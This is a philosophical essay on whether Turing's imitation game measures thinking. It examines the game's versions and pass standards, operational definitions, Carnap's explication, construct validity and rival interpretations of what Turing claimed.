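# Does the Imitation Game Measure Thinking? Turing's Test and Operational Definitions of Intelligence

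## What is the imitation game, and what question does it replace?

The imitation game is a text-only question-and-answer game in which an interrogator must work out which of two hidden players is which. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory behind the modern computer in the 1930s, proposed it as a way of dealing with the question "Can machines think?" In its most famous version, one of the hidden players, whom Turing called witnesses, is a machine and the other is a human. Any use of the game to judge whether a machine thinks, or is intelligent, is now called the Turing test.

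Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published that October in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper opens by asking whether machines can think, then sets the question aside within a paragraph. The obvious first step would be to define "machine" and "think", but if the definitions followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by something like a Gallup poll on how people use the words. Turing thought this absurd, understandably, since two polls taken fifty years apart could give opposite answers about the same machine.

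He did not go looking for a better definition. He swapped the question for one about the game, which he described as closely related to the original and free of most of its ambiguity. Later in the paper he was harsher, and called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". (Whether anyone is entitled to swap questions like this is a dispute of its own.)

Turing kept discussing whether machines can think even after replacing the question. The longest section of his paper, "Contrary Views on the Main Question", answers nine objections to thinking machines. He explained that people would disagree about whether the replacement was appropriate, so he had to hear their objections. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, sees no contradiction here because Turing answers the objections through the game and never takes up the original question directly.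 That is true of several replies but not all of them. For instance, Turing answers the theological objection without using the game, by arguing that God could give a machine a soul if He saw fit.

### The rules

Turing began with a game that has no machine in it.

1. There are three players. A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
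2. The interrogator puts questions to X and Y. The answers come back in typescript, ideally over a teleprinter, so that tone of voice gives nothing away.
3. The man tries to bring about a wrong identification. If a question about hair length comes his way, he might describe a woman's haircut of the period.
4. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Truthful answers are probably her best strategy. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.
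5. The interrogator finishes by declaring which of X and Y is the man and which the woman.

Turing then has a machine take the man's part. He replaces "Can machines think?" with the question "Will the interrogator guess wrong as often as when a man played?"

The wording does not settle who plays B. On a literal reading, the woman remains B and the machine has to pass for a woman, and some commentators think Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely. Later in the 1950 paper Turing gives B's part to a man, and in 1952 he described a version with no woman, in which the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland has the stronger case, so the rest of this report uses the version in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human being.

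Turing limited the game to text because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and no reason to mark it down for doing badly in beauty contests. Text still allows questions on a wide range of subjects. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame.

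The machine does not have to answer honestly. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the reply to 34957 plus 70764 comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is given as 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the error there, but some pages later he explains that a machine set up for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

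Turing asked whether any *imaginable* digital computer would do well in the game, not just those of 1950, which obviously would not. His earlier work had shown that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. This let him narrow the question to whether a single computer, given adequate storage, speed and a suitable program, could play A's part satisfactorily.

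### The chess version and the jury version

Turing had tried a narrower version of the idea two years earlier. At the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that went unpublished in his lifetime, he described a chess experiment with three men, A, B and C. B operates a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing moves that he carries out by hand. C sits in another room and plays against either A or the paper machine, and only the moves pass between the rooms. Turing expected C to have trouble telling which opponent he had, and said he had done a rougher version of the experiment himself.

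A and C are both to be "rather poor" players. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, draw a good deal from this phrase. They cite studies in which weak players depend more on search, trying out moves and replies, while strong players recognise familiar positions. A poor player therefore chooses moves more as the machine does, and on their reading the experiment shows a human approximating a machine as much as a machine approximating a human. Their reading is ingenious, but a plainer one is that the paper machine was not a strong player either, so a strong human opponent would have been easy to tell apart from it.

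According to Gonçalves, Turing moved from chess to conversation because of his critics. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected to the idea of machine intelligence. Turing's critics thought chess was too rule-bound to be impressive and demanded mastery of language. On this account, Turing used their standard in the 1950 game to ask what they would say if a machine met it.

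The last version comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing's fellow speakers were Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. To pass, the machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury, which Turing did not quantify. Jurors may ask anything, and the machine may use tricks such as pausing before an answer or making spelling mistakes.

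Turing also ruled out jurors who were experts on machines, perhaps because they might deny intelligence to anything whose workings they could explain. He had written in his 1948 report that whether we see intelligence in something depends partly on us, and that a person who has found out the rules of its behaviour feels little temptation to see any.

Using one witness instead of two changes the machine's chances of passing. In the 1950 game, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine, so suspecting one is a reason to think the other is human. A juror who questions a single witness can suspect every witness of being a machine. At the 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Copeland concludes that the one-witness version is harder for the machine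 to pass and that the 1950 design is better.

### Three pass lines

People use three standards for how well a machine must do to pass, and those who argue about whether a machine has passed are often using different ones.

Turing's replacement question compares the machine's results only with those of the man-woman game. Interrogators play many rounds with a man in part A, then many with the machine in that part. The machine succeeds if they guess wrong at least as often as they did with the man. Copeland therefore treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring, not just a way of introducing the idea. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed him in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and ran both games. The standard for success varies with how well the men pass for women and how well the interrogators catch them.

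Most recent experimenters have instead used chance as the standard. An interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart can only guess and will be right about half the time, so the machine passes if interrogators do no better than that. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) uses this standard. Experimenters usually report the machine's win rate, which is the share of three-player games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and 50% is the mark to reach. The standard is simple and needs no second game, but as Temtsin and colleagues point out, Turing never specified it.

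Turing predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. He did not offer this figure as a pass mark, and it would be a strange one, since interrogators who are right 70% of the time can tell the difference, if unreliably. The organisers of a 2014 event nevertheless announced a pass when Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges. Other writers have reversed the figure and reported that Turing predicted machines would fool people 70% of the time.

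His other forecasts also suggest that he meant 70% after five minutes as a milestone. When Newman asked in 1952 how long a machine would need before it stood a chance "with no questions barred", Turing answered at least 100 years. Copeland takes this to concern a more substantial kind of success than the 1950 figure. He may be right, or Turing may simply have grown more cautious. In 1951 Turing had still thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering.

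Whether the machine passes can depend on which standard is used. Suppose interrogators mistake the machine for the human in 35 games out of 100. They are right 65% of the time, so Turing's forecast has come true. But they do clearly better than guessing, so the machine fails by the chance standard. By the man-woman standard, the result depends on how often men fool the same interrogators. The machine passes if men do so in 30 games out of 100, but fails if they do so in 45.

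Gonçalves would reject the idea that any of these is the official standard, because he reads the paper as a thought experiment whose changing versions illustrate what digital computers could do, not as a protocol to follow to the letter. The text partly supports him, because after the opening pages Turing drops the comparison with the man-woman game and writes only of computers that would "do well" or play "satisfactorily". But Turing also imagined running the game with several interrogators and compiling statistics. The man-woman comparison has the best claim to be Turing's standard, though not a strong one, so a report that a machine passed means little unless it names the standard used.

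### What a pass might be evidence of

Turing's title speaks of intelligence and his first sentence of thinking, and he moves between the two without comment. In the 1952 broadcast he declined to define thinking at all, beyond "a sort of buzzing" inside his head. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that several listeners complained to the BBC about the missing definition. Rough ones will do for now:

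- Thinking is the activity of forming ideas, connecting them and judging between them, as a person does in working out a problem.
- Intelligence is the ability to do this well over a wide range of problems, and it comes in degrees.
- Understanding is a grasp of what something means, as opposed to the ability to repeat it.
- Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red.

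Something can have one of these four without having another. A student can recite a proof without understanding it, and a newborn baby in pain is conscious but can't solve many problems. So a test could be good for one and useless for another. Turing thought the game could detect understanding, and compared it to the oral exams teachers use to find out whether a pupil has merely learnt something "parrot fashion". He was more reserved about consciousness. He granted that it was mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

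Behaviourism would make the game's result much easier to accept. It is the view that having a mental state consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. For a behaviourist, being in pain is just being disposed to wince, cry out, reach for the aspirin and so on, and the behaviour isn't a sign of any further inner fact. If thinking is like that, the right kind of conversation is part of what thinking is, rather than evidence of it. Many readers have taken Turing for a behaviourist. Copeland denies that he was one, and scholars still disagree about what Turing meant a pass to show.

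Understanding that dispute also requires distinguishing sufficient from necessary conditions. A condition is sufficient for something if it guarantees it, and necessary if the thing cannot occur without it. In Copeland's example, breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, because a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Similarly, someone might hold that whatever passes the game thinks, while allowing that many thinking things would fail it, including dogs and perhaps a machine whose thinking was very unlike ours.

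### A good test, or a test that a computer could pass?

Turing believed that the game is a good test and that a digital computer could one day do well at it. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, treat the first claim as conceptual and the second as empirical. We can find out whether a computer can do well for five minutes, or for an hour, by building computers and recruiting interrogators, but more rounds of the game cannot settle whether we should then conclude that it thinks.

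Whether a machine can pass the game and whether passing shows that it thinks are separate questions, and people can combine their answers in any way. Someone in 1950 could have agreed that anything able to pass must think, and therefore been certain that no machine ever would. Today many people hold the opposite pair of views, that language models can pass and that their passing is no evidence of whether they think. The second view is harder to establish. Cameron Jones, who has run several of the recent experiments, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is now "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from humans. With this much progress on the empirical question, the main dispute is now conceptual and concerns whether the game is a good test of thinking.

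## What is an operational definition, and can thinking have one?

An operational definition fixes what a term means by the procedure for testing or measuring the thing in question. Defining thinking as whatever the imitation game tests for would therefore make the game a good test of thinking by definition. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot describes this as the orthodox reading of Turing, on which a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human's. She denies that Turing meant this, but the proposal can be judged whether or not he did.

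### Length by rod and by light

The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had managed before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ones. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) that this is why Bridgman worried about quantities nobody could measure. Einstein also influenced him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein asked how an observer would find out and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving.

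Bridgman (1927) made this a general rule in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. He argued that we know what length is once we can find the length of any object, and that there is nothing more to know: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations."

To measure a house lot, you lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark, and count how many times you do this. For a large stretch of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This works only if light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Astronomers of Bridgman's day measured the distance to the moon by sighting it from opposite sides of the earth, and nobody could check the result with a rod. For the most distant stars, they had to rely on much rougher inferences, such as from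 a star's brightness and spectral type.

Bridgman said that different operations make different concepts, so length measured with a rod and length measured with light should strictly have different names, although most people would call these different ways of measuring one thing. He allowed a single name as a convenience, provided that the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be carried out.

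Bridgman also applied the rule to questions, holding that a question has no meaning if no operation could answer it. One of his examples was whether everything in the universe, including measuring rods, might be changing size together. He expected many social and philosophical questions to prove meaningless too, and he gave readers a list of questions to consider, including whether my sensation of blue is the same as my neighbour's. Turing dismissed "Can machines think?" in similar terms, as too meaningless to discuss.

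The psychologist Edwin Boring had already tried something similar in 1923, when he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring was fairly modest about the line, though people often quote it as dogma. He called the definition narrow, offered it only as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished they had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence." The ordinary word was causing trouble. Army testers had put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen, which alarmed the public, and some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring answered that the tests measured one capacity among many.

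The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had already objected to treating such tests like rulers. He wrote that people have learnt to isolate length and weight in anything, whether soldiers or bricks, but he thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure. Boring could reply that he was only offering a starting point. He later supported Bridgman's ideas and, according to Chang, seems to have coined the word "operationism" for them.

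### The case for changing the question

Two people who disagree about whether a machine thinks can still settle whether it passes the imitation game, if they agree beforehand on a number of rounds, a time limit and a pass mark, and then run the test. Oppy and Dowe note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the time limit, the interrogators' success rate and the number of exchanges are all adjustable.

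The game also hides things that should not count, such as looks and voice, by having players communicate in text. Turing let witnesses boast of their strength or heroism but barred the interrogator from demanding a demonstration. Hiding these things is a merit, since an interrogator who could see a metal cabinet would probably make up his mind before asking anything. But it is awkward for anyone who wants the game to *define* thinking, because Turing could only judge looks and voice irrelevant if he already had some idea of what thinking is. If the procedure were the whole meaning of the word, a game with voices would test a different concept, so we could not call it a worse test of thinking.

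The imitation game can also test a wide range of abilities. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and because the interrogator makes up the questions, nobody can prepare the machine for a fixed list. Boring had noticed that no satisfactory intelligence test used a single kind of mental operation. Psychologists combined operations such as arithmetic, verbal relations and logical relations because each alone partly measured some special ability. A conversation can also combine them if the interrogator asks varied questions rather than spending five minutes on small talk.

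Finally, the game applies one standard to humans and machines. We credit other people with thoughts because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and the interrogator judges the machine on the same sort of evidence, with a human alongside for comparison. So a sceptic cannot demand something from the machine that no human player could supply. The standard may still suit humans better. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and he conceded that a machine might think very differently from a man. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought it need not trouble us if some machine could play the game well anyway.

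These are good reasons to run the game and to care about the result. Only the first, that the question can be settled, gives much support to defining "thinking" by the result. Bridgman's critics found three problems with such definitions.

### What goes wrong when a test is a definition

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would give us countless concepts of length and temperature, when scientists want a few concepts that tie many facts together. The problem is worse for the imitation game than for length, because the game can last five minutes or an hour, with one witness or two, average interrogators or experts, and any of three pass marks. A strict operationalist has to say that each version defines its own kind of thinking, and that a machine might have the five-minute kind but lack the one-hour kind.

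Bridgman's concession about names does not help, because it requires the procedures to agree where they overlap, and versions of the game need not agree. The same machine can fail by the chance standard and pass by the man-woman one. Some versions are stricter tests of the same thing, as the hour-long game surely is, but an operationalist can't say this, because "the same thing" would have to be something other than the procedure.

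A related problem is that a test that defines a concept can never be wrong about it. Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with stressing that, on the extreme view, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether a method of measurement is valid. Yet people do ask this about the imitation game, and with reason. A program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and another, Cleverbot, did better in a 2011 demonstration. Oppy and Dowe reply that these trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would fare.

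An operationalist can accept that reply, since it only says that nobody carried out the procedure properly. The usual complaint about Eugene Goostman, that the program's pose as a foreign boy excused its ignorance and odd English, is harder to accommodate. Turing's rules allow the machine to pretend, so the critics were objecting that the rules themselves let a machine succeed by something other than thinking. That objection makes no sense if thinking is whatever succeeds under the rules. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

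The remaining problem is untested cases. Bridgman accepted that his concepts were "undefined and meaningless" wherever experiment had not yet reached. This is reasonable for the inside of an electron but untenable for thinking. Almost no human being has ever been a witness in the game, so it would be meaningless to say that Aristotle, for example, could think.

The difficulty appears as soon as you try to write the definition down. Let G mean "has played the game" and P mean "has passed it".

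- If "thinks" means G *and* P, then Aristotle did not think.
- If "thinks" means *if* G *then* P, with the "if" of elementary logic, then Aristotle did think, but so does every stone. Such a conditional counts as true whenever its first part is false, and no stone has ever played.

Aristotle would surely have passed, given a teleprinter and a translator. He never played the game, so we believe this because of the books he wrote and because he was a human being like those who do pass. Once we rely on evidence like that, the game is no longer the whole of what we mean by thinking.

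Someone could avoid this problem by claiming only that passing the test is sufficient for thinking. The game then wouldn't settle whether Aristotle or the stones think, which does no harm. But a sufficient condition isn't a definition, and we would still need a reason to believe that passing is sufficient.

### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, offered a more relaxed way to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one for some purpose. He described this method, which he called explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, published in 1950, the same year as Turing's paper. The new concept can be better or worse, but not correct or incorrect, because the old one was never exact enough for anything to match it. Carnap judged the new concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its fruitfulness (how many general laws it helps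 us to state) and, only after these, its simplicity.

One of his examples is "fish", which once meant roughly any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, and they were right to, because they can make many more generalizations about fish in the new sense than about all animals that live in water. Another example is the replacement of "warm" by temperature.

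Turing described his new question as closely related to the old one and relatively unambiguous, in effect claiming similarity and exactness. How well does the new question meet all four criteria?

The imitation game matches the ordinary concept of thinking moderately well. Stones fail and most adults would pass, as they should, but infants, dogs and anyone who doesn't share a language with the interrogator also fail. Carnap accepted large departures from ordinary usage if they were fruitful. Zoologists, for example, got better laws when they stopped counting whales as fish. The game excludes dogs because they can't type, not because excluding them leads to better laws.

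The imitation game does better on exactness, or easily could. Turing's own wording leaves too much open to be fully exact, but an experimenter can fill the gaps in a paragraph. The game is also simple, with rules that fit on half a page, although the measuring instrument is a human interrogator, and some interrogators are much sharper than others.

The imitation game does badly on fruitfulness, by which Carnap meant usefulness in stating laws, not the amount philosophers have written about it over three quarters of a century. If you know an oven's temperature, you can predict whether lead will melt in it and how the pressure of a gas sealed inside will change. It is hard to think of a comparable law that predicts anything besides conversation from the fact that a machine passes the game. Oppy and Dowe report wide agreement that entrants to the Loebner Prize built their programs only to win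 the year's prize for best competitor, and did not expect their methods to lead to anything able to pass.

So Turing's replacement is a decent explication if the goal is a clear question, but a poor one if the goal is a science of thinking. Unlike an operational definition, it could improve. It would be more fruitful if win rates turned out to predict how well machines cope with unfamiliar problems. Testing that would require comparing the game with other measures, and psychologists have a method for doing so.

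### Construct validity, or the test as a fallible sign

In the 1950s, American psychologists had many tests for traits such as anxiety, but often no accepted standard to check them against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed treating the trait as a "construct", an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct. On this view, a test result is a sign of the trait and can be misleading.

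The construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl objected that a theorist who takes hunger to be a need of the body's tissues will not accept this measure, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

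They also worked through an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, but hardly at all with career aims. Together these results make ambition unlikely and anxiety much more plausible, although no single result settled the matter.

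A machine's win rate in the imitation game might reflect thinking, skill at seeming human, or gullible interrogators, and these explanations predict different things. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to check a test by coaching pupils for it. If coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is a valid measure of their intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. Turing recommended coaching machines to pause, misspell words and make deliberate errors in arithmetic. These tricks might well raise a machine's win rate, but they would not make it better at thinking on anybody's view of what thinking is. At least part of the win rate must therefore reflect something other than thinking.

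That does not make the game worthless, because validity comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how one might set upper and lower bounds on it. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in scores that they have in common. If a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as defined, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 0.60², or 36%, is relevant. The true figure seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and this estimate does not require defining creativity by any one test.

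The method requires some agreement on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one that a test is valid can convince the other that it is not. The problem is at least as bad for thinking. Someone who believes thinking requires consciousness won't accept the same evidence as someone who believes it doesn't. Turing's defenders can fairly say that he changed the question to avoid this sort of argument, but his new question is about something else, and the people arguing still want to know whether the machine thinks.

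### How temperature and the thermometer corrected each other

Checking a test against a property that we know only through tests seems circular. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature, and Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) explains how they overcame it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, describes the problem this way. We want to know a quantity X, the temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. We therefore need a law, X = f(Y), to calculate X from Y, but to discover that law by experiment, we would already have to know X.

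Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water disagree even when each is marked 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water and the space between is divided evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. An operationalist can say that there are three kinds of temperature. Anyone who believes in a single real temperature has to say that at most one thermometer is right, and then work out which, if any.

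People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold. But touch was still good enough to expose very bad instruments. For example, the reading on a water thermometer falls as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, because water contracts over that range. Better thermometers then corrected the sense of touch by giving a single reading for the lukewarm water.

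To choose among the better thermometers, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature should be. On his scale water boiled at 80, so equal parts of boiling and ice-cold water should have come to 40. In his results of 1772, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, but that made it the most accurate only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which the chemist John Dalton denied.

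In the 1840s, the French experimenter Victor Regnault found a way to check thermometers without a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, assuming only that a thing has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C up to 340°C. This check could not prove the air thermometer right, since instruments can agree and all be wrong.

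No accepted instrument could measure the heat of the potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns, where mercury boils away and glass melts, so he used the shrinkage of pieces of clay. His scale did not overlap with the mercury scale anywhere, so on Bridgman's principles he could have left it as a separate concept. Nobody was content with that, because the fire that brings a pot to red heat plainly goes on heating it afterwards. Wedgwood therefore worked out a conversion, which gave 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Daniell used rough practical knowledge to correct one of Wedgwood's precise figures, the melting point of silver. He objected that it was far too high, because everyone who worked with silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts after reaching a bright red heat.

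Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast explains that we begin from an imperfect position and use what we find to correct it. Cronbach and Meehl had used temperature to make much the same point, and they also saw this process in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the test and asked what was distorting the teachers' opinion or holding back the child's work.

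The imitation game is still judged by whether its results match people's existing opinions about what can think, just as the Binet scale was once judged against teachers' opinions of their pupils. If a machine passes and people remain sure that it does not think, most of them will conclude that the game is a poor test. This is reasonable at such an early stage, but it could become an excuse for rejecting every test that a machine passes. Daniell could support his objection with evidence from melted silver. A critic of the game likewise needs some independent sign of thinking that the machine lacks.

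Its defenders also have work to do. They could start with Regnault's check, by giving the same machine to new interrogators under the same rules and seeing whether its win rate holds steady. They would then need other signs of thinking that rise and fall with the win rate. If those signs disagree however carefully people measure them, then Bridgman's suspicion about length would be true of thinking, and we have been using one word for several different things.

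## Is passing the game a definition of thinking or evidence for it?

Someone who defines thinking by the imitation game makes the strongest possible claim for a pass, and most of the game's defenders want something weaker. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oppy and Dowe set out four claims, which run from strongest to weakest:

1. Passing is necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Everything intelligent would pass, and nothing else could.
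2. Passing is sufficient but not necessary. An intelligent thing might fail, but it is logically impossible for an unintelligent thing to pass.
3. Passing is sufficient given other facts about the world. We can imagine an unintelligent thing that passes, but no such thing could exist in the world we live in.
4. Passing is evidence. It makes it more probable that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on how demanding the game was.

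People often treat an objection to one of these four claims as an objection to all of them. One such objection is that the game is chauvinistic because some intelligent beings would fail it. Intelligent aliens might share too little of our way of life to chat with us, and an intelligent machine with scruples might refuse to pretend to be human and admit what it is when asked. This refutes the first claim, which makes passing necessary for intelligence, but not the other three. Few people have openly defended the first claim. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti (2020) hold an odd view outside these four, that passing is necessary but not sufficient. They have to answer the chauvinism objection even though, on their view, a pass does not prove intelligence.

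One imaginable machine that passes without thinking is enough to refute the claim that passing is logically sufficient for thinking, even if nobody could build it. The philosopher Ned Block proposed the look-up machine, which converses only by retrieving stored replies. A defender of the claim then has to say either that such a machine is not really possible or that it would be intelligent.

If passing is sufficient for thinking only given other facts about the world, a look-up machine too big to exist is no longer a counterexample. Those facts must be ones we can state without mental vocabulary, such as how much memory the machine has or that nobody is secretly typing its answers. If they could include "this machine has a mind", the claim would be trivial, since winning at snap would then be sufficient too. Oppy and Dowe also point out that showing look-up machines can't exist does not show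 that every other way of faking intelligence is impossible.

Counterexamples do not refute the claim that passing the game is evidence of thinking, because good evidence sometimes misleads. But the evidence may be very weak. A machine's ability to spell is also slight evidence of intelligence, and Turing never explained how confident a given result should make us.

### What did Turing claim?

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, thinks that Turing judged a machine's mental capacity simply by comparing its performance with a human's, and calls this an operational definition of thinking. Early readers such as Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, understood Turing the same way. In 1956 they described the game as a definition of thinking and saw its being operational as an advantage. Turing's text partly supports this reading. He wanted his question about the game to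 replace the question "Can machines think?", and he called success in the game a "criterion for 'thinking'".

Copeland replies that a criterion need not be a definition. He points out that Turing declined to define thinking in the 1952 broadcast and conceded in 1950 that a machine might think and still lose the game. The broadcast is the weaker evidence, because it came two years later and Turing may have wanted to avoid an argument about words on the radio. The 1950 passage is enough on its own, because a machine that thinks but loses would be a contradiction if thinking were defined as success in the game, and Turing took that possibility seriously. Hodges's phrase "operational definition" is accurate only if it loosely means any practical test, which may be all he meant.

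Copeland thinks Turing held that anything that plays the game satisfactorily thinks, but only as a truth about the actual world. A definition would have to hold in every possible world, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. His evidence is partly that Turing nowhere claims more than this, and partly an exchange between Turing and Newman in 1952. Newman remarked that a computer could find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, if you did not mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that time was the real technical difficulty, so he evidently had in mind machines that someone could build. It is unclear from the exchange whether he thought a pass by such a machine would settle whether it thinks or only be strong evidence that it does.

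Diane Proudfoot rejects both readings of the test, as a definition of thinking and as evidence for it. She starts from the last section of Turing's 1948 report, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and concludes that for Turing the observer's reaction is part of what intelligence is. She compares this view to a theory of colour on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) takes Turing's view to be that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics. Philosophers call concepts of this kind response-dependent.

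On this view, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it, but not just any observer's response counts. Just as a tomato stays red in the dark, a machine does not start thinking because it fools one gullible juror. The philosopher Shlomo Danziger goes further and reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as intelligent. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot responds by pointing out that Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll.

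Her best argument comes from the design of the game. If Turing cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have set it a series of tasks. Instead he hid a human beside it, had the machine try to deceive the interrogator, and scored the interrogator's mistakes. But the design has a simpler explanation. The interrogator is a measuring instrument, if a crude one, and the human gives the interrogator something to compare the machine with.

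The 1948 passage is also less clear than Proudfoot needs it to be. Turing wrote that our own state of mind and training help to determine how far we "regard" something as behaving intelligently. A doctor's training likewise affects how ill a patient seems, but the patient's illness does not depend on it. The philosopher Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against prejudice. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in several senses and that nothing else in that section links the word with prejudice. This is fair, but it shows only that her reading is possible. Another problem with her formula is that interrogators decide which witness is human, not whether a witness appears intelligent, so a machine could lose by seeming too clever or win by seeming dim.

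Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one exact criterion. He counts four sets of players in the 1950 paper, including one in which a machine imitates another machine. The physicist Ernst Mach had described varying the conditions in this way as the basic method of thought experiments. In Mach's example, you imagine a stone falling from higher and higher above the earth. The earth seems unlikely to stop attracting it at any particular height, so you conclude that the moon tends to fall too. Turing had shown that one computer can imitate another, and on this reading he was challenging his critics to find the point at which imitation would have to stop.

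Gonçalves also suggests a likely source for the human witness. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson mocked the mechanical tortoises of the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter by imagining one alongside a real tortoise, which would soon find the machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Turing read the lecture and marked his copy. If Gonçalves is right, Turing included the human as a concession to a critic, and we don't need a theory of response-dependent concepts to explain the choice.

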